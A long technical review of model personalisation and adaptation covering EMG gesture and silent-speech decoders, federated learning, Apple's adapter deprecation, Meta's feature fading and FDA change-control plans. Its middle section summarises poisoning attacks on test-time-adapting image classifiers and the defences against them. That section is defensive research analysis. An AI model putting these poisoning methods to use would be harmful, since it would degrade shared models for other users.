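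The prototype method leaves the encoder unchanged. It averages the encoder's outputs for each gesture and assigns a new recording to the gesture whose average points in the most similar direction. Linear probing retrains only the last layer. Scaled fine-tuning retrains the whole model, but with the encoder at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Full fine-tuning retrains the whole model at one rate. The last column of the table shows the method clinics use, a linear classifier fitted to one person's data without a shared model. Scores are F1 averaged over gestures, where 1 is perfect.

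| Database | Repetitions | No calibration | Prototypes | Linear probing | Scaled fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Clinic's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.428 | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.523 | 0.363 |
| DB1 | 3 | 0.103 | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.741 | 0.830 | 0.593 |
| DB2 | 1 | 0.198 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.707 | 0.796 | 0.671 |
| DB2 | 3 | 0.198 | 0.721 | 0.694 | 0.927 | 0.967 | 0.857 |
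| DB5 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.261 | 0.194 | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.579 |
| DB5 | 3 | 0.154 | 0.378 | 0.253 | 0.490 | 0.588 | 0.802 |

Full fine-tuning was the best of the four in every case. It beat prototypes for all 67 people in DB1 and DB2, and for at least nine of the ten in DB5.

Prototypes achieved between 52% and 78% of the gain from full fine-tuning, without any training on the device or a separate copy of the model for each user. This range overstates how well they work, because the gain is measured from the uncalibrated model, which is nearly useless. With four repetitions on DB2, prototypes scored 0.733 and full fine-tuning 0.981, so prototypes were 14 times as far from a perfect score. The clinic's classifier also takes little computation to fit, and it beat prototypes on two of the three databases. On DB5, where the encoder had only nine people to learn from, the classifier beat every other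 method.

Odeyemi and Zhang conclude from the poor results of linear probing that a new classifier on a frozen encoder isn't enough. Their prototype results count against this. For an encoder output z and a gesture average p, the prototype method picks the gesture with the highest value of

> z · p / |p|

This is a linear function of z, so a last layer with the scaled averages as its weights would make the same predictions. A linear layer on the frozen encoder can therefore reach 0.428 on DB1 with one repetition, while probing reached only 0.169. Probing probably did worse because of how its layer was trained, with only 30 passes through a very small dataset. A developer could start the last layer from the prototypes and train it from there.

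The number of training people seemed to matter much less in this experiment than for the wristband. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography*, tested the same encoder on five people from DB2 with three repetitions each. It scored 0.959 when trained on nine people and 0.971 when trained on 39. Training on only five people failed. But scores so close to 1 leave little room for improvement from training on more people.

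These tests also took place within a single recording session. *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (2026) reports that accuracy falls after the user takes the electrodes off and puts them back on. Matching the overall statistics of the encoder's outputs to the new session was the only label-free method tested that helped every person. One new labelled repetition helped about as much. Meta's participants took off and repositioned their wristbands between sessions, so Meta's decoder had already learned from some of this variation.

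### Silent speech and unseen sentences

Le, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding*, studied a device that decodes speech from eight electrodes on the lower face and neck. Their 27 participants said 50 fixed sentences aloud and mouthed them silently. The decoder started from a public model trained on 18.7 hours of recordings from one person outside the study. To personalise it to one participant, the team first trained it further on some or all of the others, then calibrated it for that participant.

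| Other participants in training | Calibration | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14 minutes | 68.0% |
| 1 | about 13 minutes | 74.4% |
| 26 | none | 49.3% |
| 26 | 1 minute | 25.4% |
| 26 | 3 minutes | 20.5% |
| 26 | 10 minutes | 18.6% |
| 26 | about 13 minutes | 21.7% |

Neither training on other people nor calibration was enough alone. The error fell most as the number of people in the training data rose from five to 15, and it was still falling at 26. Three minutes of calibration did about as well as 13, but longer recordings also meant more training steps, so the test doesn't prove the two equal. Giving each person a small extra network in front of the shared decoder made no detectable difference.

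The results are much worse for new sentences. The five test sentences never appeared in the left-out person's calibration data, but the other participants had recorded them. When Le and colleagues removed those sentences from everyone's training data, the character error rate rose from 21.7% to 78.6%, and 99.9% of words were wrong. Picking one of the 50 sentences at random gives a character error rate of 89.6%. A simple program that picks the most similar of the person's own earlier recordings, with all 50 sentences to choose from, gives 60.3%. The decoder therefore seems mostly to recognise sentences from its training data.

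This also makes the benefit of training on more people harder to interpret. Each added person brought up to 20 more recordings of the five test sentences, so the decoder trained on 26 people had up to 520. Some of the improvement may come from those repeats rather than from the variety of people. The developer in effect also fixes the list of phrases at release. Le and colleagues didn't test whether a user could add a phrase by recording it during calibration.

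### Muscle fatigue and a flattering test

Muscle signals also change as a person tires. In *FatigueFormer*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded signals from the biceps and triceps of 30 adults who held a bent elbow against a load at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their maximum strength. The decoder classified each person as relaxed, exerted or fatigued, using the person's own ratings as labels.

A standard classifier scored between 90 and 95 (F1 × 100) when its training data included the person it was tested on, and between 41 and 51 when it didn't. The first range is probably too high, because neighbouring stretches of the same recording could end up in both the training and test data. FatigueFormer, a transformer built for this task, scored between 55 and 72 on people left out of its training data.

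Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned FatigueFormer on part of each left-out person's labelled data. At 40% of maximum strength, the score rose from 72.3 to 80.4 with a fifth of the data and to 83.7 with two-fifths. But the test set included the data used for fine-tuning. If the score is treated like ordinary accuracy, a model that memorised two-fifths of the data and did no better on the rest would score 83.4 (two-fifths at 100 and three-fifths at 72.3), almost the same as the reported result. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that fine-tuning helped on new recordings.

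### Shared and local parts in federated learning

In all these studies, the developer collects everyone's recordings in one place. Federated learning avoids this by having each device train on its own data and send only model updates to a server, which averages them into a shared model. FedAvg, the standard method, repeats this process. Federated training can reduce accuracy. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of activity recognition, the shared model scored 0.81 on a common test set, 0.08 less than a model trained on pooled data. Fine-tuning on each device then improved accuracy on that user's own data.

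Personalised federated learning keeps part of the model on the device for good. With shared weights φ and local weights ψₖ for user k, a common objective is

> min over φ and all ψₖ: Σ ωₖ · Lₖ(φ, ψₖ)

Here Lₖ is user k's loss and ωₖ is that user's share of all the data. As in the two-stage objective, each user has a separate part, but this objective minimises the average loss, weighted by ωₖ. The loss of a user with 1% of the data therefore gets 1% of the weight in choosing φ, however high that loss is.

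Designers usually decide in advance which parts of the model to share and which to personalise, based on how they expect users to differ. FedRep, an early method, shares the feature extractor and keeps the last layer local, which suits users who need different outputs from similar inputs. *Unsupervised Head Network Personalization for Split Computing via Federated Learning* (2026) instead personalises the first part of the network, which seems to suit muscle signals better because the same gesture produces different inputs across users. Ditto, another early method, gives each user a complete personal model and penalises its distance from the shared one.

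A local last layer can do well on a user's own data by ignoring classes the user rarely meets. In *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore also test each user's model on classes that are rare or absent in that user's data. When they divided the classes more unevenly among users, three recent methods (pFedFDA, FedLog and pFedGM) became more accurate on local data but less accurate on a test set that weighted every class equally.

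Their own method, FedGRC, shares the whole feature extractor and personalises only the average output for each class:

> personal average = shared average + n / (n + m) · (user's average − shared average)

Here n is the number of examples the user has of the class, and m is a constant. With m = 10, the average used for the class moves two-thirds of the way from the shared average to the user's own if the user has 20 examples, and stays at the shared average if the user has none. The prototype method for muscle signals could use the same formula, with averages from the people in the training data as the shared averages. Users could then skip some gestures during calibration. At present, the method can't recognise a gesture that the user skipped.

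Lin and colleagues tested FedGRC on images of the ground from 135 simulated users with different sensors and regions. FedGRC beat the best rival on local data by 2.2 percentage points. They also took each user's lowest accuracy across local data, rare classes and unseen classes, and averaged it over the worst-off quarter of users. On this measure, it led by 4.6 points.

### The worst-served user

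Average accuracy can hide a badly served user, so *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) also measures the accuracy of the worst-served user, the average for the lowest-scoring fifth of users, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served users. The gap alone can mislead, because it also shrinks when the best-served user gets a worse model.

Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, studied users with very little data. They divided 20,000 texts among ten simulated users so unevenly that the one with the least had about 20 examples and the one with the most had several thousand. They then compared the worst-served user's F1 score with that of a small network built for the task. On news topics, a shared language model with LoRA adapters scored 0.124 higher than the small network, while training on each user's data alone scored 0.584 lower.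 The personalisation method Ditto, at its best setting, scored 0.498 lower. It recovered only 12% of the difference between training alone and sharing on news topics, and 4–5% on the other two datasets.

This differs from the wristband results, where the worst-served people gained the most from personalisation. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Those people each recorded 20 minutes, while the user with the least data here had about 20 texts, too few to train a good personal model.

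The results also depend on how the models are scored. Naseer and colleagues tested each user's model on texts from everyone, counting only the classes that user had. When the models were scored on the user's own texts instead, Ditto recovered 0%, −22% and 23% of the difference, with no clear pattern. This second score has a serious flaw, because if all of a user's texts belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class scores perfectly.

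A developer can do more for such a user by choosing a suitable backbone. On medical abstracts, a model pretrained on medical text scored 0.208 higher than the small network for the worst-served user, while one pretrained on tweets scored 0.019 lower. Naseer and colleagues found they could rank the backbones by how well each predicted hidden words in a sample of the task's text, which requires no labels or federated training. They found this rule only after the one they had planned to test fell short. It then held for one more backbone, so it is promising but needs more testing.

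These experiments test robustness to uneven data and unfamiliar classes, but not to a user who deliberately sends poisoned updates.

### Which electrodes to fit

All the muscle-signal studies treated the electrodes as fixed. Comparing the three databases in the calibration study is little help in judging how electrodes affect scores. DB5 has the most electrodes and the lowest scores after fine-tuning, but it also has the fewest people and was recorded at 200 readings a second, compared with 2,000 for DB2.

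The fatigue study comes closest to testing sensors. Zhang and colleagues calculated 31 quantities from the biceps signal and 31 from the triceps signal, then kept the 40 most informative. Twenty-two were selected in every training run at every level of effort, and 16 of those came from the triceps, although the biceps is the main muscle holding a bent elbow. A sensor fitted only over the biceps would have missed all 16. But the study did not compare one-muscle and two-muscle devices, and it ranked the quantities on data pooled from many people.

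A pooled ranking can undervalue an electrode whose signal means different things in different people, as with the two users with opposite signs. To test this properly, researchers would remove electrodes, retrain the shared decoder, calibrate it for each person left out of training, and compare the layouts by their results for the people they serve worst.

With Odeyemi and Zhang's encoder, comparing electrode layouts would take fairly little compute. The encoder processes each electrode separately, together with its position on the arm, and some electrodes are hidden at random during training, so the same network can accept any subset. Keeping eight of DB2's 12 electrodes allows 495 layouts, few enough to screen with one trained encoder and then retrain for only the best few. Odeyemi and Zhang haven't tried this. They also trained a separate model for each database in their gesture tests,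 so it's unknown how well a decoder trained on one layout works on another.

Even that test could only show which of the recorded electrode positions a device can do without. To find better positions, a developer would need to record from the people who will use the product, with electrodes placed more densely than the product's will be. The participants in the calibration study had intact limbs and those in the speech study spoke normally, so the best layout for them may not suit someone who needs a prosthetic hand or has lost their voice.

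## Attack studies on models that learn from their inputs

When a model adapts to unlabelled inputs at test time, an attacker who alters an image can spoil the answers other people get, as well as the answer to that image. Researchers call this poisoning. If the model is fixed, the attacker can spoil only the answer to the altered image.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a malicious input can affect how a model handles other inputs. The input can shift the normalisation statistics for the rest of its batch, and it can change the model's weights in a way that worsens predictions on later batches.

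The dog and car signal from the normalisation example shows the first. Suppose a batch has four dog images with a signal of 12, four car images at 8, and two images from an attacker at 24. The attacker's images raise the mean from 10 to 12.8, and the dogs' normalised signal falls from +1 to −0.14, on the cars' side of zero, even though the dog images have not been altered.

Both routes depend on people sharing a model that adapts to all their inputs together, as in a cloud service that batches requests from many customers. Wu and colleagues point out that adapting to each input separately avoids the problem but usually works less well. A device that serves one person is at risk only if someone else can influence what it records.

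### From general failure to one chosen image

Attack studies differ in what the attacker knows, how many inputs the attacker can insert, and what the attacker wants. The attacker may want the model to fail generally, on one class (for example, by classifying every stop sign as another sign), or only on chosen images.

Wu and colleagues gave their attacker the most knowledge, including the model's current weights and everyone else's images. In batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, ten malicious images made the model give a chosen image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials with each of the six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, ten malicious images succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, while 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%. When the attacker aimed to cause errors on everyone else's images, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on those images from 48% to 79% on ImageNet-C,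 for a model that adapted only by recalculating its statistics.

Few attackers could see that much. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the released weights but sees only the live model's answers to their own inputs, and uses those answers to maintain an approximate copy of it. The table shows the error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images, without an attack and under the most damaging of seven attacks.

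| Method | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Under attack, Tent went from much better than the fixed model to much worse, while CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights slowly over time, lost less than three points. On ImageNet-C, every adaptive method remained more accurate than the fixed model, whose error was 82%, even under the worst attack. A developer who expects severe natural shifts may therefore still be right to ship an adaptive model, even if some users are hostile.

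An attack that makes a model fail on all kinds of images is easy to notice, and so is one that targets a class if the model suddenly gives one answer too often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) therefore studies an attacker who wants the model to misclassify only images that carry a particular mark, regardless of what the images show. The attacker knows the released weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs.

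The tests covered ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 with five adaptation methods, in batches of 200 images. Half of each batch came from the attacker, and 5% were marked images from victims. The models gave marked images the attacker's label 79% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C, compared with under 4% without an attack. The overall mix of predicted labels barely changed.

Half a batch is a large share for an attacker to control. Average attack success fell to about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it was usually near 10%. Even 38% is a serious failure rate for a product that reads road signs or checks identities. But all the marks were digital and all the models used batch normalisation, so the figures may not apply to physical marks or to transformers with layer normalisation. Nguyen and Nguyen also judged stealth by comparing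 statistics of the predictions, and did not test whether a monitoring system would raise an alarm.

### Poisoning through shared updates

Keeping each user's inputs on their own device doesn't remove the risk if the devices share what they learn. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) simulated federated learning with ten users whose models adapt to unlabelled images. Five of the users poisoned half of their own images, so a quarter of all images were poisoned. The attackers saw the shared model but not the honest users' data or updates.

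The table gives the honest users' accuracy. "Sharing" means combining updates with FedAvg.

| Dataset and method | Alone, no attackers | Alone, attackers present | Sharing, no attackers | Sharing, attackers present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 81.8% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 68.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
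| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 66.2% | 61.7% | 65.9% | 50.7% |

The first two columns should be nearly the same, because users who adapt alone have no contact with the attackers. With CoTTA, however, they differ by 3.3 and 4.5 points, and Iftee and colleagues don't explain why. Comparing the last column with the second is therefore safer. By that comparison, the attack lowered honest users' accuracy by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C. With CoTTA on CIFAR-100-C, their accuracy fell below the 53.2% of a model that never adapted. Slow averaging worked well in Su and colleagues' tests but did not protect honest users here.

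The table also shows that, without attackers, users who shared updates did at most 0.1 points better than users who adapted alone, and usually slightly worse. Real users with less data might gain more from sharing, but a developer should measure that gain before accepting the risk.

Three other ways of combining updates, two of them designed for personalisation, gave results within 0.3 points of FedAvg. Accuracy was lower with smaller batches, but these also meant more rounds of sharing and noisier statistics, so the attack may not explain the whole drop. The main experiments included no defence. A simple cap on update size may not stop the attack, because it was designed to keep each malicious update within a size limit.

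### Defences and their costs

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a defence called SAFER that works with existing adaptation methods. The model processes each image along with four copies, each randomly blurred or smoothed. SAFER drops the version whose internal features agree least with the others and takes a weighted average of the remaining predictions. The adaptation method then learns from that average.

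The attacks were prepared on a separate model trained on similar data. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. MedBN, an earlier defence, bases the normalisation statistics on the batch median, which extreme inputs shift less than they shift the mean.

| Model | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
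| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| Adversarially trained backbone, no adaptation | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.8% |

Compressing every image as a JPEG takes little compute and gave most of SAFER's benefit. These scores also include the attacked images, so they don't show how much either defence protects other users. MedBN didn't help, but a median can't do much when half or more of the batch is malicious.

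SAFER lowered clean accuracy by less than a point on PACS but by more on other datasets. With Tent, the loss was 5.6 points on one set of photographs and 5.3 on pictures of household objects in artworks. With a method that learns from the model's own confident labels, the largest loss was 14.6 points. Processing five versions of each image also takes about five times the computation. Using two altered copies gave most of the benefit at about three times the computation, which is still a problem for a device with tight time limits.

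The SAFER defence failed against an attacker who knew about it. Koziak and Guo tested an attack that targeted the SAFER model directly and allowed for its random alterations. Accuracy on paintings fell from about 80% to between 13% and 18%, and to 6% or 7% when the attacker put in more effort. SAFER therefore protects mainly against attackers who prepare their images on another model and don't plan for the defence.

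Su and colleagues tested several safeguards by adding them one at a time to a method that minimises entropy. The figures are errors under the more damaging of two attacks:

- no safeguard: 73.9%
- learning only from very confident predictions: 46.2%
- also requiring predictions to agree across altered copies: 24.0%
- also averaging the weights slowly: 20.2%

The last figure is close to Tent's 19.7% without an attack. Su and colleagues designed one of the two attacks to get past confidence filters, but neither attack targeted the other two safeguards. They don't report how much each combination worsens performance on clean data.

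Confidence filters did not stop Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, because its inputs produced even more confident predictions than ordinary inputs did. Against MedBN, the attack still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time. CoTTA's slow averaging cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images raised it back to about 41%. Those images were not optimised against CoTTA, and an attacker who did optimise them might succeed more often.

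The developer can also build in protection by using an adversarially trained backbone. When Wu and colleagues did this, attacks with eight malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded far less often than on ordinary backbones, but attacks with 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. This was a demanding test because the attacker knew the backbones' weights. Adversarially trained backbones can also be much less accurate on clean images. In the PACS table, an ordinary backbone without adaptation scored 80.1% on these images, 22 points more than an adversarially trained one.

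Mixing the stored training statistics into those of each batch took less computation. Wu and colleagues gave the training statistics a weight of 60% and used them alone in some of the last layers. For an ordinary backbone facing 20 malicious images, this roughly halved the attack's success, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images. It is less clear whether the attacker had accounted for the mixing.

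### One backbone and many users

When many products share a backbone, an attacker can study one copy and prepare inputs for the rest. *Headless Horseman* (2020) showed part of this for models that don't adapt. An attacker who knew the shared backbone, but not the victim's data or classes, made images that fooled classifiers built on it.

Su and colleagues compared attackers who had only the released weights with attackers who also tracked the live model. Against Tent, attackers with only the released weights raised the error from 19.7% to as much as 63.0%, compared with 73.9% for those who tracked the model. Against EATA, the error was 23.8% with only the released weights and 45.2% with tracking. Adaptation therefore moves a model far enough from its released weights to hinder some attacks, but it gives Tent little protection.

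Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully prevent poisoning attacks. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), the attacker prepared inputs on a model that had a different design from the target but was trained on the same data. When a fifth of the inputs were poisoned, the adaptation method Tent lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points of accuracy, depending on the type of image.

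None of these studies tested one set of malicious inputs on many users' separately adapted models. The results on single models suggest that such an attack would work, which is a reasonable inference while the users' models remain close to the original. But the attacker would also have to get the inputs to each user. In a shared cloud service, by contrast, a single upload can affect everyone in the batch.

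### What a developer can settle before release

| Choice at release | Test against attackers | Did the attacker plan for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training statistics in the last layers | Helped (Wu and colleagues) | Unclear |
| Learn only from confident predictions | Mixed results (Su and colleagues; Nguyen and Nguyen) | Yes, in one of Su and colleagues' attacks |
| Average weight changes slowly | Helped for single models, but not in the federated test | Not fully |
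| Return random weights to their released values | Helped alone, but added nothing to the other safeguards (Su and colleagues) | No |
| Run a frozen copy alongside and compare answers | Not tested in these studies | – |
| Roll back the whole model | Not tested in these studies | – |

Limiting how many weights can change isn't a reliable safeguard. Tent adjusts only normalisation weights, but it was the most vulnerable method in the CIFAR-10-C table above, because those weights affect every answer. How fast the weights can change and which inputs can change them seem to matter more.

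A frozen copy would give the device answers that no other user's input can affect. If the adapting model began to disagree sharply with the frozen one, the device could stop adapting. But the two should also disagree when adaptation is working, because adaptation is meant to correct the frozen model's mistakes. The developer would therefore need to find a threshold that separates the two cases. Running both models also takes extra time and memory.

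*R.I.P* (2024) describes an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It concludes that once a model has collapsed, the only remedy is to reset every weight to its released value. The selective resets of Lim and colleagues respond to a skewed mix of predictions, so they would probably miss Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, which leaves the mix almost unchanged. Resets at fixed intervals don't depend on the mix of predictions, but they can't correct answers the model has already given. They also don't stop an attack that works only through the current batch's statistics, because such an attack doesn't change any weights.

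## What released products and device rules show

In nearly all the experiments so far, the backbone or set of inputs stayed the same while users adapted to it. But companies also replace backbones and withdraw inputs after releasing a product, and whatever users built on the old version then has to change or stop working. Most public information about these changes comes from company documents and regulators' rules, which describe plans far more than results.

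### Adapters that fit only one model version

Apple ships a language model in the operating systems for its phones, tablets, computers and headsets. In the 2026 generation of these systems (version 26), app makers could specialise the model for their own apps. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple fixes the base model and the app maker trains a LoRA adapter for it. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, and any number of apps can share the base model.

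An adapter is a correction to particular weights, so it suits only the model it was trained on. If a task needs a certain weight to be 3 and the base model has it at 1, the adapter learns to add 2. If a new base model has that weight at 2.5, the old adapter pushes it to 4.5, which is further from 3 than it would be without the adapter.

Each version of Apple's adapter training toolkit matches one version of the base model, so app makers had to train a new adapter for every version. The base model changed at least once while the toolkit was in beta. App makers whose customers were on different system versions needed several adapters, and Apple advised keeping them on a server so that each device could download the right one. Apple also told app makers to retest every adapter for each model version, including for safety.

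All this is manageable as long as the vendor supplies the tools, but Apple has stopped doing so. Its last toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. When an app maker asked in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* whether a new toolkit was coming, the answer was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. In scwl's thread *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple support engineer called the toolkit deprecated and suggested Core AI, a new framework, for further customisation.

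Apple's operating system updates replace the base model on customers' devices, so an app maker can't stay with the old version as someone who has downloaded an open model can. The app maker still has the training examples and tests, and can use them to adapt another model or write a better prompt. Apple had advised trying prompts and calls to outside tools first, partly because adapters need retraining after system updates.

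These pages show that adapters stopped being usable, but not how much that mattered. Apple gives no figures for how many apps had adapters, or for how well the new base model does their tasks without one. Some app makers may no longer need an adapter, while others may have lost a function their customers relied on.

### Taking a feature away from a running model

Meta's advertising models use thousands of features drawn from people's past behaviour. Each costs money to store and compute, and some must be removed for privacy reasons. Removing one typically means waiting for a scheduled retraining, in a cycle of three to six months. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built to avoid the wait.

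The system hides a feature from a growing share of requests, usually 1–2% more each day. It logs the inputs as the model received them, without the hidden values. The model already trains regularly on these logs, so it gradually learns to predict without the feature. Engineers use an A/B test to choose the speed beforehand, and the system can pause or reverse the process if predictions get worse.

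When Meta removed 50 important features at once, online performance fell by 0.83% during the rollout, compared with 0.37% when it faded them out. Abrupt removal also caused a disturbance that took 7 to 10 billion additional training samples to correct, while the faded models needed no recovery. Di and colleagues also report that earlier abrupt removals had led to several production incidents.

The first comparison is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. During a steady fade from 100% to 0%, the model still has the feature for half of all requests on average. If the two figures are averages over the rollout, and the damage is proportional to the share of requests without the feature, a model that learned nothing would lose about 0.42%, only slightly more than the measured loss. The same arithmetic may explain why fading roughly halved the daily rise in prediction error in the offline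 tests, regardless of feature or model type.

The recovery figures are more convincing, because a model that hadn't adapted would not have settled smoothly once the feature was gone. When the fading models had the feature for under 10% of requests, they were still about 0.3% ahead of models that had lost it all at once, which also suggests they had adapted. But their lead was smallest, about 0.2%, early in the fade, when they still had the feature for most requests and should have been furthest ahead. Di and colleagues don't explain this, and they report no margins of error for the online results.

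By 2026 Meta had faded 275 features in 14 batches. It estimates that this avoided about 140 retraining runs and cut annual infrastructure costs by about 15%. Di and colleagues acknowledge that if a feature interacts strongly with others, even a small cut in its availability can have a large effect, and the model may still need a full retraining.

For a developer whose customers train their own models, the larger obstacle is timing. At 1–2% a day, a fade takes 50 to 100 days. Meta controls both the features and the models, and its models train continuously, so they can adapt during the fade. If a customer refits only once a year, their model would get steadily worse over those months and end up as bad as if the feature had been removed at once. The developer would have to announce the schedule early enough for customers to refit during the fade. A sensor failure can't be scheduled, so customers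 would need a second model, prepared in advance, that works without that sensor.

A fade is easy to reverse only while the company still computes the feature, and most of the savings presumably come from stopping that computation. After that, anyone who wants the feature back has to rebuild the system that supplied it and wait for new records, like the clinic that adds a question to its form too late.

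### Changes that a device maker plans in advance

Makers of medical devices have less freedom to change things after release. In the United States they generally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency approve certain future changes along with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for a device that uses AI. FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance recommends the same three parts:

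- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve,
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against criteria set in advance, and releasing the update,
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can have it seized.

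In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a maker has tested software for analysing skin lesions with one camera, and its plan allows for other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can add two more phones once tests show equivalent performance. A heat-sensing camera is outside the plan, so using one would require a new submission. In effect, the maker has to define before release the range of inputs its model may later learn to use.

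Plans can also cover changes for a single site, which FDA calls local adaptations. The maker has to state which local conditions would justify a change and how often to expect one. In FDA's example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings starts with too little data on patients with a particular condition. The maker later retrains the model for those patients, checks the results against the outcomes and adverse-event rates in its protocol, and installs the update only at the sites it applies to. In a second version of the example, the maker can't obtain the reference standard it had promised to test against and uses another. The plan covered the change, but the maker needs a new submission because it didn't test the change as the plan specified.

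A single hospital may not have enough patients for such a test. If 40 of its patients have the condition and the model classifies 80% of them correctly, the margin of error on that 80% is about 12 percentage points either way. A maker could set looser criteria for small sites, or pool similar hospitals and give up some local fit. It has to choose when it writes the protocol, before it knows which sites will want an update.

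Automatic updates are even harder to plan for. The FDA is willing to consider them and suggests that makers limit how far an update can go. But the protocol also needs acceptance tests, so a maker who wanted to use test-time adaptation would probably have to collect labelled cases regularly from each site, which removes much of the method's appeal.

The version each update is compared with also matters. Suppose a plan accepts any update that loses no more than 3 points of sensitivity (the share of true cases the device detects). If the maker compares each update only with the one before, five updates that lose 2 points each would all pass, and the device would lose 10 points of sensitivity in total. In the agency's example of a patient monitor, the maker prevents this by comparing the retrained model with the original device.

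### What is known about authorised plans

Most devices are still authorised without a plan for later changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (17%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. Total authorisations for AI devices had reached 1,614 by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The makers of the 28 devices obtained permission to make changes, but the count doesn't show how many have made any, or for how many sites.

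One maker has published a test of an update made under its plan. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only the scan, and the updated version also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

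| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it, correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The versions gave different answers for only ten patients, and these figures imply that the new one was right about eight of them. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 points worse than the old one on either measure, and it passed comfortably. That margin is generous because the test finds only 41% of cases, so a version that found almost a quarter fewer could still have counted as no worse. Among patients whose breathing capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs didn't help where the disease is hardest to detect.

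The maker's way of handling missing inputs is the most useful idea for other developers. Not every hospital measures forced vital capacity before the scan, so the product keeps the first version of the model and uses it when the measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. The old model did no worse on these patients than the new one did on the rest, but only eight of the 29 had the disease, too few for a reliable comparison. A developer who adds an input after release can do the same so that sites without that input can still use the product.

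The update was the same for all sites, so it provides no evidence about local adaptation. The maker had tested the first version on the same 300 patients, whose records came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues could therefore compare the two versions fairly, but they had no results from hospitals using the new one.

*AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI, points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. It also notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation, so there may be few adapted devices to study. FDA does ask makers who submit a plan for updating a device how they will monitor its performance in use, how they will notice a decline in particular groups of patients, and when they would return to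 an earlier version. Some makers may therefore have data on whether updates made under these plans have helped or harmed patients, but nobody else can tell until they publish it.

### Later changes under EU law

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception. A high-risk AI system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and pass another after any substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider (normally the company that developed the system) defined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that record has to be, so a provider can't be sure that a general phrase such as "retraining on local data" would be enough.

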